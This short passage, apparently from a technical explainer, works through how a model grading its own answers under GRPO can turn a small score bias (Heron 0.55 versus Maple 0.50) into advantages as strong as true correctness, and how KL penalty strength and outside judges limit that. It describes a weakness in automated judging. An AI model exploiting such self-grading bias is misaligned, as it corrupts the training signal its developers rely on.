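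When a model grades its own answers directly, as DeepSeek-V4 sometimes does, even a slight bias in the grades can matter. Suppose it scores Heron 0.55 and Maple 0.50. In a group with four of each, GRPO subtracts the mean score and divides by the standard deviation, 0.025, which gives Heron an advantage of 1 and Maple −1. A checker that marked four answers correct and four wrong would produce the same advantages, so the 0.05 gap pushes the model toward Heron as strongly as if Heron were correct and Maple wrong.

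A KL penalty limits the effect only if it is strong enough. By the formula above, a 60 percent preference for Heron would become about 80 percent with *β* at 0.05, but more than 99 percent with *β* at 0.01. A judge from another developer would help only if it had different preferences, and the five models Blumer and colleagues tested shared several preferences.
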